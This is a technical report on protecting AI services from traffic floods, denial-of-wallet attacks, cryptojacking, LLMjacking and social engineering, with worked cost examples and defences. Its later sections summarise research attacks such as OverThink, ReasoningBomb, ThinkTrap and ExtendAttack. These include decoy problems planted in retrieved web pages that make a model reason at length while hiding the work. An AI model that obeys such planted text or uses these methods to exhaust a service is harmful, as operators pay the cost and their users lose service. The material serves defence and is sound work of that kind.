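# Defending AI services and their computers against denial-of-service, social engineering and cryptojacking

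## How an AI service is built, and what attackers want from it

An AI service makes a trained model available over a network, for example through a chatbot or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send text and get text back. The models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive and shared by many users at once, so attackers have reasons to target these services that have little to do with what the model knows. They crowd out paying users, run up the owner's bills, use the processors to mine cryptocurrency, or secretly sell access to the model. Sometimes they get in by tricking someone who has a password. Most of the defence is ordinary computer security applied to unusually expensive machines. The problem specific to language models is that the cost of a single request can vary several hundredfold, and nobody knows it for certain until the answer is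 complete.

An AI service usually involves two organisations: the *operator*, which offers the model or an application built on it to users, and the *host*, the cloud or data-centre company whose computers the operator uses. A third company may have trained the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists that model as available directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An operator's cloud account can therefore pay for both computers and model answers, and a thief with the right password can buy either at the operator's expense.

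### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant of an online shop about a late parcel. The application first checks the customer's login, which tells the operator whose use to count. A public chatbot without a login has little more than the visitor's network address for this, and an attacker can change addresses cheaply. The application then assembles the prompt, the text that the model will actually read. It adds the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some pages from a delivery database, so a question of fifteen words can reach the model as several thousand tokens. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes and by which providers usually bill.)

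Next the prompt goes to an AI gateway, a server between applications and models that routes each request to one of several models. The gateway needs API keys to do this, which are secret strings that a program sends in place of a password and that anyone with a copy can use. Gateways therefore accumulate secrets. The gateway program LiteLLM, for example, may hold keys for the model providers, its own master key, records of the keys it issues to users, and its database connection details, according to Microsoft's (2026) account of three break-ins at AI systems.

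If the operator rents the model, the gateway forwards the prompt and the remaining steps happen on the provider's machines. If the operator runs its own model, the prompt goes to a model server, a program that feeds work to the GPU. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the open-source model server vLLM. The server turns the text into tokens, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue. A scheduler picks requests for the next step and reserves GPU memory for them. After each step, the server checks whether a request has finished, because the model has produced its end-of-text mark or the answer has reached a length limit. If it has, the server frees the request's memory, and the answer travels back through the gateway and the application to the customer.

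A large service spreads its model servers over a cluster, a group of machines to which an orchestrator such as Ray or Kubernetes assigns jobs. Anyone who can send the orchestrator commands can run programs on those machines. The cluster usually belongs to a cloud account, and an administrator of that account can start more machines and turn on other paid services. Much of the software comes from outside suppliers, including open-source projects, and a malicious update runs with the same permissions as a legitimate one. Staff hold the passwords to these systems, and support desks can reset those passwords.

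### One token at a time

*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes how a language model handles a request in two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. The GPU works on all the prompt tokens in parallel, so its calculating speed limits how fast this phase runs. In *decode*, the model writes the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones in the prompt and the answer. To avoid recomputing intermediate results for those tokens at every step, the server keeps the results in GPU memory. This store is called the KV cache, after the "key" and "value" vectors it contains. Each decode step reads the request's entire cache and adds one token's worth to it. This involves little calculation and a lot of reading, so memory speed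 limits decode more than arithmetic does.

Every pass also has to load the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Loading them to generate one token for one user would leave most of the GPU idle, so the server batches many users' requests into a single pass. Under *continuous batching*, a finished request leaves the batch after any pass, and a waiting one can take its place immediately.

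Batching is efficient, but it also lets one user slow down another. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, the time for one pass is a fixed overhead plus a contribution from each active request, so every request in the batch delays all the others. During decode, a request's contribution grows with the number of tokens it has in the cache. Each request also occupies cache memory for as long as it runs, and the amount depends on the model's dimensions and the request's length. New requests must wait when no memory is free.

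### Equal on the network, unequal in cost

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a maximum answer of 128,000 tokens. At those prices, a prompt of 1,000 tokens (a few kilobytes of text) that asks for a brief summary and gets 100 tokens back costs one cent for input and half a cent for output. A prompt of the same length that draws out the longest possible answer also costs one cent for input, but its output costs $6.40, so the whole request costs about 427 times as much as the first. The service can't predict this difference from the size of the incoming messages. Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 and $40, have the same fivefold gap between input and output.

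Reasoning and repeated text also make some requests cost more than others. A reasoning model writes intermediate working before its answer, and the operator pays for those tokens too. OpenAI explains that a higher reasoning setting does not change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and so the total cost. Repeated text lowers the cost, because the server can reuse stored results when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for this cached input, compared with $10 for fresh input.

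Prices are only a proxy for the load on the machine. Ramani and Tantawi give the load itself. For a prompt of n tokens that the server reads in one pass, and an answer of m tokens, the total work is

W = β(n + m) + γ[n + m(n + (m + 1)/2)]

where β is the time to compute one token and γ the time to read or write one token's entry in the cache. The first term grows in proportion to length. The second contains m multiplied by itself, because each new token means reading back all those before it. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, lengthening the answer from 100 tokens to 4,000 multiplies the computing term by about 4.5 and the cache term by about 113. Which of them dominates depends on the model and the GPU. Ramani and Tantawi tested their model on two fairly small open models, with average prompts and answers of 64 to 4,096 tokens, and predicted the average time between output tokens to within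 about 5% and 8%. The formula is less certain for the very long answers that a large reasoning model can write.

Ordinary requests to an AI service already vary widely in size. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that a commercial platform served between April 2025 and April 2026. Prompts ran from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens and most answers from 10 to 1,000. The paper's totals imply averages of about 5,800 tokens in and 410 out. The time to complete a request rose in proportion to the length of the answer but hardly at all with the length of the prompt, since a longer prompt mainly delayed the first token. Models with similar request counts could put very different loads on the machines. An attacker who looks for requests that need a lot of computation can presumably find ones that strain the machines more than the regular customers'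 requests did.

Watching a request as it runs does not help much either. In the production data behind *ServeGen* (2025), the length of an answer so far did not predict how much was still to come. An operator who waits until a request looks compute-heavy has already used most of that compute, and still cannot tell when the request will stop.

### Five attacks and their motives

A *denial-of-service* (DoS) attack makes a service slow or unavailable. It is *distributed* (DDoS) when it comes from many machines. Attackers can target an AI service's network connection or its model servers. A large volume of traffic can fill the connection before any request reaches a model. A much smaller number of long-running requests can tie up the model servers and leave the network almost idle.

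*Denial of wallet* leaves the service running and drives up its usage costs. The attacker often does exactly what they would do in a DoS attack, and the effect depends on the operator's contract. A surge of compute-heavy requests causes a queue if the operator has a fixed set of GPUs, but a larger bill if it pays a provider by the token. Many operators also use autoscaling, which rents more machines as demand rises. Ramani and Tantawi built a controller of this kind to keep response times within a target. Request volume alone doesn't distinguish an attack from legitimate demand, so during an attack such a controller rents machines at the operator's expense to speed up responses for everyone, including the attacker.

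*Cryptojacking* is using someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. *LLMjacking* is using or reselling access to language models through stolen credentials or unprotected servers, at the owner's expense. A cryptojacker has to run a program on the victim's machines, but an LLMjacker can succeed with just a copied API key, without breaking into any computer the operator controls.

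*Social engineering* means deceiving a person into giving access, running malicious software or approving an action. Attackers rarely benefit from the deception itself and use it to reach something else on the list.

| Attack | Asset attacked | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service | Network connection, gateway, GPU time | Usually indirect: extortion, harm to a rival, protest | Outage or slow answers, lost customers |
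| Denial of wallet | Pay-per-use account and its budget | Harm to the operator, at little cost to the attacker | Inflated bills; a service that stops when its budget runs out |
| Cryptojacking | GPUs, other processors, cloud accounts that can start machines | Cryptocurrency without the cost of hardware or power | Rent and electricity, slower work, an intruder inside the system |
| LLMjacking | API keys, cloud accounts with model access, open model servers | Free use of costly models, or income from reselling it | Token charges, used-up quotas |
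| Social engineering | The access and authority that staff hold | Passwords, keys, approvals, installed software | Whatever that access opens |

### Where the public classifications put them

Security teams often have to report risks under standard headings, and two public catalogues cover most of the risks described here. One is from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (an inference is one run of a trained model to answer a request). The entry covers both denial-of-service and denial of wallet, since both exploit the same missing limit. It also covers copying a model by collecting its answers, which is more a theft of intellectual property than an attack on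 availability. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the entry to two long-known weaknesses, uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) and excessive iteration (CWE-834), in the second catalogue, CWE, which covers software of every kind.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August, in which unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. The wording also changed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, quotes a passage on attackers who trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". The passage lists stolen credentials as one of the means, so the category includes LLMjacking. The new rank mostly reflects how worried practitioners are,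 because by Invicti's account their votes supplied three quarters of the score and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents supplied only one quarter.

MITRE ATT&CK, the other catalogue, sorts intruders' actions by purpose. Its entry *Resource Hijacking* (2019) covers the use of compromised systems for resource-intensive tasks, and is filed under "Impact", the heading for harm to the victim. Two of its four subdivisions matter here. *Resource Hijacking: Compute Hijacking* (2024) covers cryptojacking. *Resource Hijacking: Cloud Service Hijacking* (2024) mentions LLMjacking and adds that an intruder may first switch on a cloud service that the victim was not using. An operator can therefore be billed for model access even if it has never bought any through its cloud account.

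OWASP's entry describes a weakness in an application, while ATT&CK's describes what an attacker does after gaining access. A flood of resource-intensive prompts from outside fits OWASP's entry, mining fits ATT&CK's, and LLMjacking fits both. Neither entry covers the deception of staff. ATT&CK also warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop resource hijacking, because it abuses features that the system is meant to have. That is fair for the last step, since a mining program requests a GPU just as any other job does. Earlier steps, such as stealing a key or finding an open management page, are much easier to prevent.

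Those steps also tend to lead to more than one kind of loss. In all three of Microsoft's cases, the intruders went after credentials, and in two they also deployed mining software. From a single LiteLLM gateway, they collected provider keys, copied key records from the database behind it, and prepared the machine for mining. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) records a campaign in which attackers mined on the GPUs of exposed Ray clusters. In each case, the attackers probably got in through exposed software.

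An attacker can gain the same access by deceiving an employee. For example, an engineer receives what looks like a security alert from the cloud company, follows the link and types an administrator's key into a copy of the real login page. The attacker then uses the key to enter the cluster, starts mining jobs on the GPUs through the orchestrator, steals the provider keys from the gateway to sell, and uses the remaining machines to flood someone else's service with traffic.

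## Keeping a service reachable under traffic floods

A traffic flood makes a service unavailable by using up a resource the service needs to answer requests. In an AI service, this can be network bandwidth, memory in the equipment that tracks open connections, or GPU time. Defences start far from the GPUs, where discarding a packet uses almost no resources, and become more selective as requests get closer to the GPUs.

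### What each kind of flood exhausts

A *bandwidth flood* fills the connection between the service and the internet with packets, whose content doesn't matter. Attackers often send them from a botnet, a collection of infected devices such as cameras, home routers and television boxes. They can enlarge the flood by amplification. A bot sends a short query to a public server, for example one of the DNS servers that translate website names into network addresses, and forges the victim's address as the sender. The server then sends its much longer reply to the victim. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, roughly estimates that 100 megabits per second (Mbps) can overwhelm a single server and 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

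A *connection-state flood* fills the memory used to track connections. Most web traffic uses TCP, in which two computers exchange opening messages before they send any data. The server and any firewall or load balancer in front of it store an entry for each new connection in a table. An attacker who starts millions of connections and completes none can fill these tables while the network link still has spare capacity. *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises data from the network-monitoring company Netscout in which firewalls and load balancers failed this way. Some floods of billions of packets per second also overwhelmed individual router components and cut off customers who were not targets.

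AI services probably have less room in these tables than ordinary websites, because a streamed answer keeps its connection open while the model generates it. At 250 requests per second, answers that take ten seconds keep 2,500 connections open at once, compared with 125 for web pages that load in half a second.

An *application flood* consists of complete, valid requests, which the service processes like any others. *Apps, APIs, and DDoS 2026* (2026), a report from Akamai, another traffic-filtering company, includes generative AI services among the systems whose processors and memory these floods exhaust. Akamai's count of application-layer attacks rose by 104% between 2023 and 2025, though the company says that many come from cheap bots whose operators haven't studied the target, and that some have no effect. Attacks often slow the service and raise its infrastructure bill without causing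 a visible outage. Attackers also combine methods. One Akamai customer faced a botnet that switched between network and application floods.

### A flood of five megabits per second

The following example uses invented but plausible numbers. An operator has a 10 Gbps connection and enough GPUs to generate 200,000 output tokens per second. Its customers send 250 requests per second, and the average answer is 400 tokens long, close to the average in the commercial traffic that Nixon, Durbin and colleagues analysed. The customers therefore use 100,000 tokens per second, half of what the GPUs can generate.

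An attacker now takes control of 2,000 devices. Every 20 seconds, each one sends a prompt that draws out a 4,000-token answer. Together they send 100 requests per second, which require 400,000 tokens per second, twice what the GPUs can produce. With the customers' requests, total demand is two and a half times capacity.

The same attack uses little bandwidth. Totals in Cloudflare's report on July to September (2026) imply an average of about 6,600 bytes per blocked web request. At that size, the attack adds 5.3 Mbps of incoming traffic, about 0.05% of the connection's capacity. Each device sends three requests per minute, as a person might, so a rule that blocks any address sending more than ten per minute would catch none of them.

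Work now arrives 300,000 tokens per second faster than the GPUs can complete it. After one minute, the backlog is 90 seconds of work for the whole cluster. After ten minutes, it is 15 minutes of work. A real cluster would probably do worse, since in Ramani and Tantawi's formula the work needed for an answer grows faster than the answer's length.

### Spreading and filtering traffic upstream

Large networks announce the same address from many sites, a technique called anycast, and the internet's routers carry each packet to a site that is close in network terms. An attacker's devices are in many places, so their traffic reaches many sites. Cloudflare has sites in more than 330 cities, with a combined capacity of 500 terabits per second (Tbps). CyberInsider reported that Cloudflare had blocked a flood of 31.4 Tbps in late 2025, the largest disclosed at the time. Spread evenly, it would have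 put about 95 Gbps on each site. That is still close to the level at which Cloudflare expects an unprotected data centre to fail, so the sites have to filter traffic as well. Real floods are also uneven. Brazil alone was the source of 21.4% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked in the second quarter of 2026.

Few AI operators can build such a network, so most would rent one. Their GPUs stay in a handful of data centres, and the rented sites accept connections, discard attack traffic and pass on the rest. This only works if the data centres refuse traffic that doesn't come through the rented sites. Otherwise an attacker who learns the data centres' addresses can flood them directly.

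Filtering has to happen upstream of the operator's connection, because a filter behind a full link receives only the traffic that got through. Bandwidth floods against an AI service are fairly easy to filter because its legitimate traffic is almost all web requests. The upstream network can discard unrequested DNS replies, for instance, without examining them further. A filter can handle floods of half-finished connections with SYN cookies, encoding the details of each connection in its reply and storing nothing until the other side responds. A sender with a forged address never receives the reply, so it can't respond correctly.

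Application floods are harder to block because the filter has to read the requests. This usually means the filtering company decrypts the traffic, including users' prompts, which an operator whose customers need confidentiality may not be able to accept. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, found that nearly 70% of application-layer attacks came from botnets Cloudflare already knew. About another 20% came from fake or automated browsers or had other suspicious features. These figures cover only the attacks Cloudflare recognised, so they don't show how many it missed.

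The filters also have to run all the time. Of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter of 2026, 96% ended within ten minutes and 98% stayed below 1 Gbps. An engineer who has to switch on a filter by hand will usually be too late for attacks this short, though Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it sells always-on protection. The after-effects of a short attack can last for hours or days. Operators also can't assume that their internet provider will step in. In Netscout's data, providers acted against only 23% of the attacks observed in the first half of 2026, and often gave priority to their own shared equipment.

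### Shared addresses and honest bots

The simplest filter blocks addresses that send too much traffic. But a university or mobile network can put thousands of people behind a single public address, and a limit strict enough to stop a bot would lock them all out. Attackers also exploit shared addresses through residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary household connections, so blocking such an address also blocks the household. Other attackers spread a flood over many addresses in the victim's network to keep the traffic to each one below the alarm threshold. Pogorelec warns that broad blocks against such attacks can disrupt customers.

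Websites often test suspicious visitors with a puzzle or a hidden browser check. An API can't do this because its legitimate customers are programs. Even on ordinary websites, treating people as normal and bots as suspect no longer works well. Cloudflare's annual founders' letter (2026) describes automated traffic as overtaking human activity. Many AI agents use the web through automated browsers that look much like those attackers use.

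Attackers have started disguising their bots as AI traffic. StormWall, a Russian company that sells protection against floods, recorded such attacks in September and October 2026, according to CNews' *На Россию обрушились DDoS-атаки с участием ботов, маскирующихся под ИИ-трафик* (2026). An operator that admits every program claiming to be a well-known AI agent lets these bots in, but it would lose real customers by blocking them all. A program can easily copy another's name, so a secret key or a cryptographic signature is better evidence of its identity.

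### From the login to the GPU

The gateway should check a key or login session before it assembles a prompt, searches a database or queues anything for the model, because the check takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to write an answer. The check itself must also require little computation. Password checks are deliberately slow to hinder guessing, so a flood of login attempts can exhaust the login servers. Yoachimik and Pacheco list login pages among the targets of application floods. Requests with a signed session token avoid most of this work, because the gateway can verify the signature without a password check.

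Suppose 80% of the attacker's devices in the example have no valid account. Refusing their requests leaves 80,000 tokens per second of attack work. Adding the customers' 100,000 brings the GPUs to 90% of capacity, so answers slow down but everyone still gets one. The check fails if the attacker has registered accounts for all the devices, which is easy when registration is free and automatic. Requiring a phone number or a payment card makes accounts more expensive to create, but it also deters some genuine users. A public chatbot without a login can't use this defence.

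An *admission queue* behind the identity check limits how much work can wait. Without a limit, the queue grows until users give up, and the GPUs spend their time on answers for people who have left. If the operator in the example accepts ten seconds of waiting work, the queue fills in less than seven seconds. The service then has to refuse 60% of requests, but the answers it gives arrive in time to be useful. In practice the limit is only approximate, because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. The queue can only count requests or assume each answer will be the longest permitted, and it works much better with token quotas.

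Refusing requests can add to the load, because programs often retry immediately after an error. Customers' own software can therefore prolong an overload after the attacker has stopped. The server should include a wait time in each refusal, and programs should lengthen and randomise their delays after each failure. The server should also cancel a request when its user disconnects.

A queue that refuses requests at random turns away both customers and attackers. *Load shedding* instead decides which requests to refuse using priorities the operator set beforehand. For example, overnight batch jobs can wait, and new or anonymous users might come after established accounts. An operator can also switch to a smaller model or shorter answers before refusing anyone. Suppose paying customers account for 40,000 of the 100,000 legitimate tokens per second, and all the bots have free accounts. If paying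 customers go first, 160,000 tokens per second remain for free accounts, which request 460,000.

| Defence in the example | Work requested, tokens per second | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | The backlog grows by 90 seconds of work every minute |
| Limited queue, random refusals | 500,000 | 60% of customers' requests fail; the rest get timely answers |
| Identity check that stops 80% of the bots | 180,000 | Every customer gets an answer, more slowly than usual |
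| Paying customers first, all bots on free accounts | 500,000 | Paying customers get answers; about 65% of free work fails |

An attacker can get around the measure in the last row by buying some cheap subscriptions, which moves them into the protected group. The operator then has to limit what each account can use.

### Letting one part fail alone

The website, the login and the API can each have their own addresses, gateways and limits, so that a flood against one leaves the others working. If a flood takes down the login page, API customers with valid keys can continue, and so can people who are already logged in, if their sessions don't depend on that page. The separation has to include less visible parts such as DNS, because a flood against the DNS servers for the operator's domain makes every service under that name unreachable, even if each has its own gateway. DNS floods and amplification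 together made up 34.3% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026.

GPUs are the expensive part to separate. If the chatbot and the API share a pool of GPUs, a flood through the chatbot also slows the API, but giving each its own pool leaves some GPUs idle on an ordinary day. As a compromise, the operator can reserve a minimum number of GPUs for each service and lend any that are unused to work it can interrupt.

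In November 2023, an outage at OpenAI affected ChatGPT, the API and two smaller products, Playground and Labs. The company's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November. OpenAI reported a fix at 12:41 but was still seeing outages at 17:23. At 19:49 it attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, more than 25 hours after it began. The log doesn't list the component that failed, so the flood may have hit a shared entry point or the model servers themselves.

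OpenAI did not name an attacker. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* reports that a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram at 15:05. The Stack reported that the group gave OpenAI's support for Israel as its reason. The group made its claim almost five hours before OpenAI mentioned a DDoS attack, which slightly supports the claim, but the outage had been public for three hours and the group could have guessed the cause. Krebs on Security (2024) later listed OpenAI among the group's targets when reporting on US criminal charges against two brothers accused of running it. An indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice describes tools that relayed attack traffic through large numbers of proxy devices, which would have made the traffic difficult to block by address.

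Even OpenAI had trouble telling an attack from a surge in legitimate use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had linked that week's outages to unexpectedly high interest in new products, and its engineers had earlier mistaken the surge of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack. During the November outage, one API user received the error "429 – Too Many Requests", which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* described as consistent with an attack. A server can send the same error whenever a customer exceeds a usage limit, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

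DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, faced a similar ambiguity on 27 January 2025, just after its app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reported that the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, while existing users could still log in. For a time it accepted only phone numbers with China's +86 prefix, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Its status page recorded degraded website and API performance, and TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reported that registration problems continued the next day.

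DeepSeek never called it a DDoS attack in those notices. TechRadar's *DeepSeek forced to pause new signups following large scale cyberattack* presented that only as a possibility, inferred from the affected systems. A rush of new users could have caused similar symptoms. Limiting registration was a reasonable response in either case, since it reduced the load from new users and kept the login open for existing ones. But it also turned away people outside China just when they were most interested in joining.

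### Counting floods against AI companies

Few of the attack figures that large network operators publish concern AI companies. In its two 2026 reports, Cloudflare counted a total of 41.4 million network-layer attacks and about 44 trillion application-layer attack requests between January and September. These figures cover all its customers, and Cloudflare gives no separate figure for AI. In the first half of the year, Netscout recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide, while Cloudflare blocked 23.2 million at the network layer alone. The two companies observe different networks and may differ in what they count as one attack, so neither total is the number of attacks across the whole internet.

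The most recent AI-specific figure is from September 2025. Yoachimik and Pacheco report month-on-month spikes of up to 347% in application-layer attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services, though they don't give the starting level. They connect the spikes with public worry about AI that month, but their only evidence is that the two happened at the same time.

Cloudflare's *Global expansion in Generative AI* (2025) reports that the company blocked 197 billion potential attack requests to generative AI services in about a year, of which 39 billion belonged to DDoS campaigns. That is less than 0.3% of the attack requests it blocked across all customers in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The periods differ, so this isn't a true share, but it suggests that AI companies received a small part of the total. Request counts are also a poor measure of harm to an AI service.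 The flood in the worked example, which overwhelmed a GPU cluster, would add only 60,000 requests to these totals in ten minutes.

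## Capping the cost of a single request

An attacker can get past identity checks by using a valid account, or by planting text on a web page that other people's requests retrieve. So the operator also needs to limit how much computation a single request can use. That limit is hard to set, because an honest user with a difficult problem may need almost as many tokens as an attack uses.

### From sponge examples to reasoning models

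In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described *sponge examples*, inputs that make a neural network use far more time and energy than other inputs of the same size (*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, 2020). *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold on language-processing models whose internals Shumailov's team could inspect. It also reports that a single input increased the response time of a commercial translation service, whose internals the team couldn't see, from about a millisecond to several seconds.

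With modern language models, attackers only have to make the answer longer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the length of an answer, including any reasoning, as

L = min(C, K − n, S)

where C is the operator's cap, K is the most text the model can handle at once, n is the length of the prompt, and S is the length at which the model would stop by itself. All four are in tokens. An attacker tries to raise S, and an operator can respond by lowering C.

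Early attacks on language models raised S by searching for strings that stop the model from producing its end-of-text mark. These strings were usually gibberish, so they were easy to spot. Attackers can use ordinary language against reasoning models, which tend to keep checking their work when a problem has many small steps, contradicts itself or lacks information. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that reasoning models can produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. Many services hide this reasoning, so users notice only that the answer took a long time.

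### Hostile text in an innocent request

Many applications add web pages, documents or emails to a user's question before they send it to the model. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can edit one of those sources but never contacts the application. The attacker inserts a harmless but laborious decoy problem, with instructions that lead the model to solve it and leave it out of the final answer. A user who asks a normal question still gets a normal answer, but the operator pays for the extra computation.

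Some easier problems make better decoys than the hardest ones. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps working on a Sudoku because it can check each small step, find mistakes and go back. Their decoys were Sudokus and Markov decision processes, a type of planning problem that also takes many small calculations.

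Their largest test used nine models and three datasets: 100 factual questions from FreshQA, 100 questions about short passages from SQuAD, and 150 puzzles based on long stories from MuSR. With OpenAI's o1, the average number of reasoning tokens rose from 570 to 7,150 on FreshQA, a 13-fold increase, and from 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD, a 46-fold increase. The largest increase on MuSR was 12-fold, with o4-mini on one of three types of puzzle. Answers on FreshQA and SQuAD stayed about as accurate, and nearly all left out the decoy. In a separate demonstration, ChatGPT took 93 seconds instead of 11 to answer a question about a document with a decoy in it.

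Suppose an application handles 10,000 requests a day, each answer takes 500 output tokens, and the operator pays $10 per million output tokens. The output costs $50 a day, but would cost $2,300 if every answer used 46 times as many tokens.

A real attack would probably cost much less than that. The ratio on SQuAD is so high because its questions needed very little reasoning without the decoy. Across all the datasets, the decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, so a 500-token answer would grow to roughly 7,500 tokens, which makes the daily cost $750. This assumes every request retrieves a poisoned page. If only one in a hundred does, the attack adds about $7 a day. To do serious damage, an attacker needs a source that many requests retrieve, such as a popular encyclopedia article or a page in the application's own help centre.

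### Hostile users

An attacker with an account can directly send prompts that take a lot of computation to answer. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has one or more fixed-price subscriptions, which limit the number of messages but not the number of tokens used to answer them. They trained a language model, ReasoningBomb, to write short puzzles that lead to very long reasoning. During training, a small neural network predicted the length of the reasoning in about 0.2 milliseconds, using the internal state of an open model that had just processed the puzzle. This avoided waiting for a full answer to every trial puzzle, which would have slowed the training as the puzzles improved. The training runs on the attacker's own computers, so the target's operator sees none of the trial and error.

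Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on seven open models and on Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The most effective version led to answers averaging 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for short factual questions. Another version led to answers of 17,096 tokens from prompts that averaged only 60 tokens, so a limit on prompt length would not prevent the attack. But the most effective version used only about 1.6 times as many tokens as problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, which took 11,926.

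*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs even less knowledge of the model. The attacker can send prompts to an API and see the answers, but nothing else. A program tries variations of a 20-token prompt, measures the length of each answer, and moves towards the variations that produce the longest ones. The researchers tested eight models of very different sizes and cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens. On DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed only about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that reached this limit, at a cost of roughly 2 cents and 10 cents respectively. Prompts that worked on one model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated ones, so an attacker usually has to search on the target itself. An operator could look for signs of this search, such as a series of odd short prompts from one account with steadily longer answers.

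In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid extra work inside the question by replacing some of its letters with numbers in various number systems and adding a note on how to decode them. The model has to work out each letter before it can start on the task. They tested four models on mathematics and programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 used 2,153 tokens instead of 769 and took 36 seconds instead of 17, but still solved 97.6% of the tasks. On the 2024 AIME problems, which already needed a lot of reasoning, its token use rose by only 38%. An attacker could also encode the text of a web page this way.

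The fifth attack, from *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026), breaks the logic of mathematics problems. It splits each problem into its premises and its question, then removes premises or swaps parts between problems. A genetic algorithm keeps the versions that produce the longest and most hesitant reasoning and recombines them over several generations, using about 60 queries. The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase in length, compares the longest answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1, on one dataset. On the same dataset, the average answers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Thinking became about four times as long. In another test, Wang and colleagues developed the problems on a small open model and sent them to the four larger models, whose average answers became 2.3 to 8.1 times as long.

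| Attack | Who sends the request | Example of the effect | Designed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | An innocent user, whose request retrieves hostile text | o1 on SQuAD: 160 to 7,440 reasoning tokens | Filters for harmful content and injected instructions; users who check the answer |
| ReasoningBomb | A hostile subscriber | Average of 18,759 tokens across ten models | Perplexity filters; language models that judge prompts |
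| ThinkTrap | A hostile API user | Answers of 4,096 tokens, the test's limit, from 20-token prompts | Limits on requests per minute |
| ExtendAttack | A hostile API user, or an innocent one who retrieves hostile text | o3 on HumanEval: 769 to 2,153 tokens | Simple pattern filters; users who check the answer |
| Genetic search by Wang and colleagues | A hostile API user | o3 on the MATH dataset: 416 to 1,618 tokens | No particular filter |

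More capable models may resist some of these attacks. When Zhu and colleagues added OverThink's decoy to programming tasks, o3 often recognised it as irrelevant, and its answers grew only from 769 to 951 tokens. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which presents a newer attack, also describes such decoys as handcrafted and effective only on specific models. However, Kumar and colleagues measured increases of 6-fold on FreshQA and 20-fold on SQuAD with GPT-5, a later model than o3. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so an operator should test its own model rather than rely on the published figures.

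### Output caps and reasoning budgets

An output cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. Unlike a filter, it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It also limits the operator's output bill to the number of requests multiplied by the cap and the price per token. For the application with 10,000 requests a day, a cap of 2,000 tokens limits the daily output bill to $200. The only cap on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be the model's own maximum of 128,000 tokens, which would allow a daily bill of $12,800 at the same illustrative price. An operator that rents a model should therefore set a lower cap in its own requests.

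Liu and colleagues simulated how different caps would affect a server with eight GPUs. Most of the requests were short factual questions, but one in ten was a ReasoningBomb puzzle.

| Output cap, tokens | Fall in honest requests completed per minute | Share of computing time used by the 10% of hostile requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
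| 32,000 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

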